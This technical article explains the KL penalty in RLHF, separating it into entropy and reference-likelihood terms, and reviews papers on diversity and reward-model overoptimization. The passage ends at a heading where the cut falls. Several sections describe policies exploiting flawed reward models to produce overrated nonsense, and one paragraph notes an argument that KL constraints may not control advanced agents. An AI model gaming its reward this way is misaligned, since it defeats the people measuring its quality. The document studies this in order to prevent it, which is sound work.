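# Exploration and reward-model reliability in RLHF: one KL penalty or separate controls

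## The KL penalty and the two jobs it is given

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually lower the score by a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from an earlier version of itself. The penalty measures this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty, while alternatives tend to appear for one generation of models and then drop out of use.

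Researchers commonly expect the KL penalty to keep the model's responses varied and to keep them close to the kind of text on which the reward model's score is reliable. A single coefficient, β, sets the strength of both effects.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked out the basic scheme on simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained an agent on a reward learned from the answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the scheme to summaries of Reddit posts, and their recipe is convenient to follow.

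Stiennon and colleagues began with supervised training, fine-tuning pretrained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to predict summaries written by people. Each resulting language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A frozen copy of this supervised model later serves as the reference policy, and the KL penalty measures how far the policy being trained has moved from it.

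Next, labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. The task is hard even for careful people. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a shared subset, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The third step turns the choices into a reward model, which gives each response a single number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

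$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by giving the human-written summaries an average score of 0.

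In the last step, the policy trains against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the policy, scores them, makes the better-scoring ones more probable, and limits how much each update can change the policy. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

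RLHF is vulnerable because the policy maximizes a proxy reward, the reward model's score, rather than the true reward, the quality people care about. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model had limited capacity and learned from comparisons over a fairly narrow range of summaries. When they optimized hard enough against an early version of it, its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

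### Entropy, density ratio and KL divergence

A toy example illustrates three quantities that describe how training changes a policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is a plain summary, B is a better summary, and C is nonsense that the reward model overrates. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. After some training, the policy gives them 27.2%, 48.1% and 24.7%.

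Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log \pi(y|x)$$

Entropy is zero when one response has all the probability. With three responses, it peaks at log 3, about 1.10 nats using natural logarithms, when all are equally likely. Here it rises from 0.72 nats in the reference policy to 1.05 in the trained policy, so the trained policy is more varied.

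The density ratio compares the two policies on one response: π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x). It is about 0.45 for A, 1.2 for B and 25 for C. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses that the trained policy produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence in the example is 0.68 nats, and nearly all of the positive part comes from C. In practice, as Lambert explains, the training code samples a response rather than summing over all possible texts. It adds up the log-probabilities that each model assigns to the response's tokens and subtracts one total from the other.

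The KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so a response that the policy has stopped producing adds nothing to it, however good that response was. A policy that always answers A has no variety, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, which is less than the 0.68 nats of the varied policy above. Real responses are long and no single text has a 60% chance, so collapse onto one exact text produces a much larger divergence. Partial narrowing, though, produces little divergence at any length. A policy that keeps a fraction f of the reference policy's probability and drops the rest has a divergence of log(1/f), which is 0.69 nats for discarding half and 4.6 nats for discarding 99%.

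### The objective and its optimum

With these definitions the standard objective is short. The policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

which amounts to giving each sampled response the reward r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The exact solution is known:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

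Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add to one. We can prove that π* is optimal by dividing the objective by β and writing r/β as the logarithm of e^{r/β}. The reward then merges with the reference policy inside the logarithm, leaving −KL(π‖π*) + log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, only −KL(π‖π*) matters, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

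So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. The trained policy in the toy case is in fact this optimum for β = 1, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 4 for the overrated C. Other values of β give the following:

| | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.72 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 45.6% | 48.8% | 5.6% | 0.87 | 0.08 |
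| β = 1 | 27.2% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 0.38 | 3.83 |

Weakening the penalty moves the policy steadily further from the reference. Variety, measured by entropy, first rises because probability moves to responses that used to be rare, then falls as probability concentrates on C.

The formula also implies that the odds between any two responses equal their odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^{(r₁ − r₂)/β}. Two responses with equal scores therefore keep their original proportions, and a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its score. The strength of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their main runs. At the exact optimum, a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% human preference, would then multiply the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Training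 runs stop well before that point, so both β and the amount of training limit how far the policy drifts from the reference.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior belief, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π* as the updated belief. They argue that maximizing reward alone must turn a language model into a degenerate distribution, because that objective gives no credit for a spread of answers. On this view, the penalty is part of the developer's goal as well as a limit on optimization.

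Two other papers describe the same optimum differently. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the penalty as a limit on KL divergence within which the policy maximizes reward. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead minimizes KL divergence while keeping the average reward above a floor. Whether a developer sets β, a KL budget or a reward floor, the result is a point on the same one-dimensional curve of policies.

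### How one penalty came to have two purposes

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a prior policy. In that paper, the prior policy was a sequence model trained on data.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the KL penalty to chatbots. Their models learned from a fixed batch of recorded conversations and could not try anything new during training. In this setting, ordinary reinforcement learning overestimates the value of actions with little data behind them, steers towards those actions, and never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. The penalty kept the chatbot to realistic language that the batch was likely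 to contain. Jaques and colleagues also pointed out that the penalty splits into a reward for likely text, which they used for realism, and an entropy term, which they used for diversity.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then used the penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They listed three purposes for it. The penalty acted as an entropy bonus, kept the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and, for story continuation, defined part of the task. Labelers judged only the style of the continuations, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

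Ziegler and colleagues ran into a practical problem with β as well. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. At each step, the controller calculates how far the measured divergence is above or below the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits this error to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the error.

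As a result, β rises by up to 2% per step when the policy has drifted past the target, and falls by up to 2% when the policy is too close to the reference. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Adjusting β this way makes the amount of drift predictable, but the developer still sets only one number, which doesn't specify how the policy drifts. By the log(1/f) rule, 10 nats would be enough for the policy to discard all but one part in 22,000 of the reference policy's probability.

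A year later Stiennon and colleagues cut the list to the two purposes that later work repeats. They wrote that the KL term "acts as an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore", which deters it from collapsing to a single mode. It also stops the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". They gave these as reasons for their design and did not test the two effects separately.

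The explanation spread with the method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to fit a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, gives both reasons for the constraint. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists protection against exploiting the reward model, response diversity, and a well-posed optimization problem. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists two roles, but a different pair: keeping the policy near the reward model's training region and limiting how far it moves as it improves.

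Both claims have critics. On diversity, *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* argues that a policy can satisfy the objective with a narrow set of high-reward responses while staying close to the reference in KL divergence. The odds formula supports this when reward gaps are large compared with β, but responses that score equally well do not displace each other. On reliability, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the harm a flawed reward can do without fixing the flaw. The paper also cites recent large training runs that succeeded with no KL penalty, but its clearest example used rule-based rewards on reasoning problems. Unlike a learned reward model, a rule that checks a final answer has no training distribution for the policy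 to move outside, so such runs are weak evidence about whether a learned reward model can do without the penalty.

### Three meanings of "exploration"

The phrase "encouraging the policy to explore" hides an ambiguity, because researchers use the word for three different things.

Exploration can mean variety in the finished model's outputs, so that a user who asks for ten story ideas gets ten different ones. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* uses the word in this sense when it argues that RLHF does not make a policy explore the full range of acceptable answers. This kind of variety cannot explain why Stiennon and colleagues' summaries were good, because they sampled at temperature zero in their final evaluations. At that setting a model always takes the most probable next token, so each model gave one fixed summary per post.

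Exploration can also mean variety among the samples drawn during training. PPO learns only from responses the policy produces, so it can't reinforce a good response that is never sampled. Developers often control this variety separately. Christiano and colleagues tuned an entropy bonus in their robotics experiments because they were concerned that the agent would explore too little while its reward function kept changing. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) trained its PPO baseline with a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference and an entropy term to encourage exploration, each with its own coefficient.

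The third sense of exploration is trying something because its value is unknown. Christiano and colleagues did a version of this when they trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. On some tasks, this crude rule did worse than picking pairs at random. The purpose of this kind of exploration is to learn where the reward model is wrong, not to produce variety. A KL penalty tends to discourage it, because the responses that nobody has judged are often ones that the reference policy rarely produces.

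In the toy case, exploration in the first two senses conflicts with reliability. Of the settings in the table, β = 1 gives the most varied policy, but a quarter of that policy's output is nonsense that the reward model overrates. Doubling β cuts the nonsense to 6% but also makes the policy somewhat less varied. An actual developer also has only one coefficient to adjust, and doesn't know which responses the reward model overrates. Can one coefficient and one reference policy do both jobs well at once?

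## Splitting the penalty into an entropy term and a reference-likelihood term

A single β ties the two jobs together because the KL divergence contains both of them. The logarithm of a density ratio is one logarithm minus another, so the penalty separates into two averages:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; -\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\pi(y|x) + \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \;=\; H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

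The first term is the policy's entropy. The second, the reference-likelihood term, is the average log-probability that the reference policy gives to the trained policy's responses. Its negative is the cross-entropy. Jaques and colleagues pointed out this split in their chatbot work.

A policy that always writes the same common phrase has zero entropy and a high reference likelihood, while one that spreads its probability over many gibberish strings has high entropy and a low reference likelihood. The KL penalty trades the two terms one for one, so if the policy's entropy rises by one nat, its text can become on average 2.7 times less likely under the reference without increasing the penalty.

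### Two coefficients and their optimum

Nothing forces that exchange rate on a developer. With an entropy coefficient α and a reference coefficient β, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Setting α equal to β recovers the standard objective. Any other choice is equivalent to a KL penalty of strength β plus an entropy bonus with coefficient α − β, which is negative when α < β. This requires only a small change to the training code, where the reward for each sampled response becomes r − α log π + β log π_ref.

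The optimum follows by the same method as before. Define an adjusted score s(y) = r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x), so that the objective is the average of s plus α times the entropy. Dividing by α turns it into −KL(π‖π*) + log Z(x), where

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,e^{s(y)/\alpha} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

For a given reward function, β alone determines how the adjusted score ranks responses, because it sets how much reward a response needs to make up for being unlikely under the reference. α determines how strongly the policy favours the top of that ranking, but can't change the order.

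### What extra entropy costs in a small example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. D is the usual answer, E is a sound alternative, and F is so unusual that the reward model's training comparisons contained hardly anything like it. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, and their proxy rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The reward model is right about D and E, but F's true reward is −5.

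| α | β | D | E | F | Entropy (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| near 0 | 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 94.4% | 5.6% | under 0.001% | 0.22 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 80.3% | 19.6% | 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 65.8% | 32.6% | 1.6% | 0.71 | 0.966 | 0.870 |
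| 1 | 0.1 | 42.6% | 37.0% | 20.3% | 1.06 | 0.943 | −0.258 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 71.2% | 28.7% | 0.07% | 0.61 | 0.971 | 0.967 |

Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 while holding β fixed raises E's share from a fifth to a third, as a developer who wants variety would hope. But it also raises F's share 33-fold. The reward model scores each appearance of F 5.9 above its true value, so the average overestimate grows from 0.003 to 0.096. The average proxy reward falls by only 0.014, so a developer watching that number would see nothing alarming.

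As α approaches zero, the entropy term disappears from the objective, and the policy puts all its probability on D, the response with the best adjusted score. The policy is still fully protected against F, but its responses no longer vary.

The last row shows an ordinary KL penalty at twice the strength. Entropy rises about half as much as it does from doubling α alone, and the probability of F barely increases. The KL penalty does well in this example because the reference already favours the two good responses. If F were an excellent answer that few people think of, the same penalty would suppress it just as much.

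This protection also has a limit. F is 600 times rarer than D under the reference, so at β = 0.1 its penalty is larger than D's by 0.1 × log 600, or 0.64. Once F's proxy reward passes 1.64, it outranks D at every α. With a proxy reward of 2.0, F makes up 97% of the policy's output at α = 0.1 and 80% at α = 0.2, so here extra entropy reduces the damage. In general, raising α moves probability from responses whose adjusted score is above the policy's average to those below it. Extra entropy therefore increases the damage from an overrated response while it is still rare and reduces it once the response dominates the output. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

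### Raising the entropy coefficient: Soft Preference Learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proposed separate coefficients in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calling the method Soft Preference Learning. They were concerned about how the standard objective handles disagreement among people.

Their central result concerns two responses, y and y′, where a fraction p of people prefer y. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly gives y an advantage of log[p/(1 − p)]. Putting this gap into the optimum gives the policy's odds:

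$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and 80% of people prefer y, setting both coefficients to 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power. The odds become about a million to one, so the policy produces y 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so 0.1 is at the mild end of the range. With α = 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the policy's answers match the population's preferences.

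Milder preferences are also amplified, with a 55/45 split becoming 88/12 at α = β = 0.1. An exact tie doesn't change, which limits how much of the lost variety between equally good phrasings this argument can explain.

Whether amplification is a fault depends on what the 20% represents. On a question about how to reduce income inequality, a model might well need to convey a minority view. If the 20% are labelers who misread a response, amplification works like a majority vote and removes their errors. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the dataset of human comparisons behind some of their experiments, and the paper cites work that attributes much of the disagreement to noise. Slocum and colleagues found that a value of α between β and 1 worked best in practice. Proportional representation also depends on how accurately the reward model scores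 every response, and in the α = 1 row of the table, F makes up a fifth of the output.

Raising α at fixed β is the same as taking the ordinary KL optimum, raising every response's probability to the power β/α, and renormalizing. Slocum and colleagues call the ratio α/β a global temperature. Raising it flattens the distribution over whole responses but keeps their order. The usual sampling temperature is applied to each token choice separately, which can reorder whole responses, so that a broken sentence becomes more likely than a good one. Global temperature adds no information about where the reward model is reliable.

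To train such models they adapted direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the optimum for the reward gives r = α log π − β log π_ref plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, leaving

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha d \,-\, \beta d_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where d is the trained policy's log-probability for y minus its log-probability for y′, and d_ref is the same difference under the reference policy. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Ordinary DPO has β in both places.

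In their first experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps, with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They compared this with sampling from a DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and used three measures of diversity (distance between text embeddings, logical disagreement, and variety of content) and three of quality (win rate on a chat benchmark, average score from a separate reward model, and likelihood under the reference). The two-coefficient models offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. In six of the nine, they also did better than DPO with more sophisticated sampling rules that cut off improbable tokens.

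The samples show the difference. The DPO model kept naming the doctor Dr. Amelia when asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative. At a token temperature of 1.4, the names varied, but some stories broke down into stray code and non-words. At a global temperature of 2, the stories varied and mostly stayed coherent. Fluency is a weak guide to quality, though. One sample answer at that setting, about class and nationality, relies on a Frantz Fanon quotation that looks invented, even though it includes a page number.

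The second experiment tested mathematical problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference comparisons. They then drew 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 200 from MATH (competition problems), and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

| Solved within 128 attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | α/β = 1.1 | α/β = 1.2 |
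|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

Extra entropy helped on hard problems and hurt on medium ones. With a single attempt at the hard GSM8K problems, plain DPO still did better, at 1.43% against 1.24% for α/β = 1.1. The order reverses by 128 attempts because a problem with success rate p per attempt gets solved within N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Raising p from 0.5% to 1% lifts the chance over 128 attempts from 47% to 72%, whereas lowering it from 50% to 40% makes almost no difference. A policy therefore solves more problems over 128 attempts if it gains a little accuracy on those it nearly always fails, even if it loses some on those it would solve anyway.

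The advantage is real but easily lost. On hard GSM8K problems, raising the ratio from 1.1 to 1.2 turned a gain of almost 10 points into a loss of nearly 6. When both methods used min-p sampling, which cuts off improbable tokens, DPO did best on hard GSM8K and the two-coefficient model did best on hard MATH. With 200 problems per dataset, gaps of two or three points mean little. The evaluation also assumes that the right attempt can be picked out of 128, which is possible with an answer key but may not be with a learned reward model.

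The third experiment tested calibration, meaning whether a model that puts 70% on an answer is right 70% of the time. On the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. Raising the global temperature reduced the calibration error to below the original model's. Ratios slightly above 1 also improved accuracy.

These experiments are good evidence that α controls variety in practice. They provide much less evidence about responses like F, because training used a fixed set of comparisons and never had a policy search for text that a reward model overrates. The reward model that scored quality was also trained on the HH-RLHF comparisons, so it could share the blind spots of the policy it was scoring.

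The trained models also seem to have been far from the theoretical optimum. If the reference gives 99.9% to one sensible next word and spreads 0.1% evenly over 10,000 unsuitable ones, then at a global temperature of 2 with equal rewards, the optimum weights each word by the square root of its reference probability, and the unsuitable words get 76% of the total. Yet Slocum and colleagues report that their models' output never became mostly nonsense, even at much higher settings. The likely reason is that fixed comparisons contain little nonsense, so training had no opportunity to raise its probability. A policy that samples its own responses during training would have more chances to encounter it.

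### Less entropy for accuracy, more for coding agents

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) moves α in the opposite direction. Its method, H-DPO, splits the penalty in the same way but mostly sets the entropy coefficient below β. The paper motivates this with an example that fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing KL divergence made the curve straddle both peaks and put much of its probability in the valley between them, where the reference has little, even though this objective is reputed to settle on one peak. Reducing the weight on entropy moved the curve onto a peak. For a language model, the valley would correspond to text that blends two good answers into a poor one.

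Omura and colleagues trained Mistral-7B models on UltraFeedback with α between 0.8 and 1.2 times β, using three random seeds:

| α/β | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | MMLU-Pro | IFEval (following instructions) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

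A small reduction in α helped on all four tests, but the gains were modest. On GSM8K, scores varied by about two points between seeds, which is as large as the improvement. At α = 0.8, the coding score fell below DPO's.

Sampling temperature explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and those for Soft Preference Learning, which came from nearly the same training recipe. Omura and colleagues varied the temperature as well as α, and found that a model trained with low α tolerates a higher temperature. On MMLU-Pro, the low-α models gave more varied output at equal accuracy. With many attempts per problem, low α still did better on GSM8K, but on HumanEval α = 1.1β did better beyond 100 attempts. They suggest that maths problems reward precision because they have one right answer, while a coding task has many valid solutions. The two groups' GSM8K results still disagree somewhat,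 which could be because Slocum and colleagues separated problems by difficulty or because they used a β ten times the recipe's usual 0.01.

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents EntroPO, a method that raises entropy for agents that fix bugs in software repositories over many steps of searching, editing and running code. EntroPO keeps a KL penalty of 0.1 and adds an entropy bonus of 0.01, so β = 0.1 and α = 0.11 in the notation used here.

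The argument for the entropy bonus concerns two correct solutions with the same reward. When the entropy coefficient α equals the reference-likelihood coefficient β, the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them, so a solution that is rare under the reference stays rare. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that with weak regularization or equal rewards, the objective itself tends to specify a policy concentrated on one region, whatever the training algorithm. Setting α above β makes the rarer solution relatively more likely. The effect is small at EntroPO's setting, where reference odds of 100 to 1 become about 66 to 1.

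On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 43.8% of issues after supervised training and 49.8% after training with the DPO form of EntroPO. With 16 attempts and a procedure for selecting the best, it reached 57.7%. We can't credit most of that rise to entropy, because preference training and repeated attempts help on their own. In a cleaner comparison, against the same preference method without the entropy bonus, Yu and colleagues found that EntroPO did better with a single attempt and that its lead grew with more attempts. Raising the sampling temperature didn't reproduce the benefit.

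E and F in the worked example are the case that their argument describes. Both have a proxy reward of 0.9, and the reference favours E by 399 to 1. Doubling α cuts that ratio to 20 to 1. This is an advantage for EntroPO because the preferences came from unit tests, so the reward is about as reliable for a rare patch that passes as for a common one. With a learned reward model, the same effect is dangerous because the 0.9 may be an error, and errors are hardest to rule out for rare responses.

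### The case for equal coefficients

Korbak and Perez give the main theoretical reason to keep the two coefficients equal. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, here the reference model, by the evidence, and the prior has an exponent of one. Setting α to twice β replaces the prior with its square root, which halves its weight in log-probability.

Equal coefficients are appealing because they make the reference the best policy when the reward model gives every response the same score and so provides no evidence. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the policy in the worked example instead moves to 53.9%, 43.9% and 2.2%, making F 22 times more common without any evidence in its favor. Setting α below β sharpens the policy, also without evidence. Omura and colleagues note the same oddity in their own penalty, which is not a true divergence because it isn't zero when the two policies are identical.

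Unequal coefficients also give a Bayesian update, but from a prior flatter or sharper than the reference, so the test supports α = β only if the developer trusts the reference's probabilities as they stand, including the very small ones. If supervised training has already narrowed the reference too much, a flatter prior might be better. Korbak and Perez say that their perspective offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters.

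Their argument that the training objective should include some diversity of outputs is stronger. Maximizing reward alone causes collapse even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, so neither better search nor better labels would prevent it. They concede that a user who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. Even then, they argue, a full distribution lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable text is often poor. They also point to methods that train a model towards a target distribution without maximizing reward and work about as well as penalized training. From this they infer that penalized training succeeds because it matches a distribution, rather than because it pursues reward.

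A reference treated as a prior can still be unsafe. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy's behaviour. The adjusted score suggests this could happen because protection comes from the reference giving bad behaviour a very low probability, and a predictor that represents its uncertainty accurately can't do that for all bad behaviour.

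The contrary view is that staying close to the reference is a temporary measure. A system that has to act should choose the output that looks best given what it knows, and that choice is rarely random, so a policy with zero entropy is often the right end point. Someone who wants ten different story ideas can reward the set for being different. Someone who plans to try a problem repeatedly can reward an answer for succeeding where earlier ones failed, which makes near-copies worthless. Both rewards target variety directly, whereas resemblance to ordinary text produces it indirectly. On this view, the penalty is still useful during training because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its movement enough for the people or models supplying the reward to keep up.

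Whether the reference is needed permanently depends on how good human feedback can become. If people can learn to judge even difficult outputs accurately, the reference can be removed later. If they can't, for instance because nobody can check whether a model's claims are true, closeness to human text carries information that the reward lacks. The reference also makes reward modeling easier, because the reward model only has to adjust an already sensible distribution rather than score any possible text.

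Separate coefficients are useful even to a developer who wants a single best answer, because the developer can lower α towards zero late in training and leave β where it is. With one coefficient, removing the randomness also removes the protection against reward-model errors. Suppose the reward model overrates F slightly more than before, scoring it 1.1 against D's 1.0. With β fixed at 0.1, lowering α to zero leaves D as the only answer. If α and β shrink together, F overtakes D once they fall below about 0.016, which is inside the usual range for β. As they approach zero, the policy gives F, which is worth −5, every time.

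## What an entropy bonus does on its own

With β at zero and α unchanged, the objective still rewards variety but no longer ties the policy to the reference. The optimum becomes π*(y|x) ∝ e^{r(x,y)/α}, so two responses with the same score are equally likely, however strange one is. In the example with the usual answer D, the sound alternative E and the overrated oddity F, setting α = 0.1 gives D a probability of 58% and E and F 21% each. The average proxy reward is 0.96, about the same as under the reference policy, but the average true reward is −0.29.

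This problem is worse with real text because odd strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. The optimal policy gives a single good summary more probability than all of them combined only if its score exceeds theirs by more than 216α.

### RLHF without a reference

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, ran this experiment on language models. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, performs well on fixed sets of comparisons, and they showed that its formula follows from maximizing reward plus entropy, with the entropy coefficient divided by the response's length. This gave them some reason to expect the same objective to work when the policy writes its own responses during training, and they tested whether it did.

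The experiments used Pythia models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts, the task Stiennon and colleagues used. The training algorithm, RLOO, samples several responses to a prompt and credits each with its score minus the average score of the others. The KL runs used the standard penalized reward. The entropy runs replaced it with r − (α/|y|) log π(y|x), where |y| is the response's length in tokens. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset to measure how often the model's were better.

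| Model | Objective | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Supervised training only | | 30–35% wins |
| 1B | Reward with KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | 50–55% wins in well-behaved runs |
| 1B | Reward plus entropy | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 1B | Reward plus entropy | 10⁻⁷ | Reasonably strong |
| 1B | Reward alone (α = 0) | 10⁻⁷ | About 50% wins |
| 2.8B | Reward with KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
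| 2.8B | Reward plus entropy | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | No run beat supervised training |

At 1 billion parameters, the runs with an entropy bonus did about as well as the run without one. The low learning rate probably explains the respectable results in both cases. It kept the policy from moving far before training ended, although the KL divergence from the reference was still growing almost linearly. At 2.8 billion parameters, even a learning rate one-twentieth of the KL runs' was too high.

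The KL penalty was not a safe default either, because small changes in its coefficient were enough to make a good run overoptimize, and the right value differed between the two models even on the same dataset.

SimPO's success on fixed comparisons is consistent with these results because, as with Soft Preference Learning, a fixed dataset gives the policy no chance to search for text that a reward model overrates. SimPO also requires a minimum margin between the preferred and the rejected response, and Çağatan and Akgün suggest that this margin partly substitutes for the reference policy. But at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, their 1-billion-parameter SimPO models overoptimized at every margin they tried.

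### Why entropy rose as quality fell

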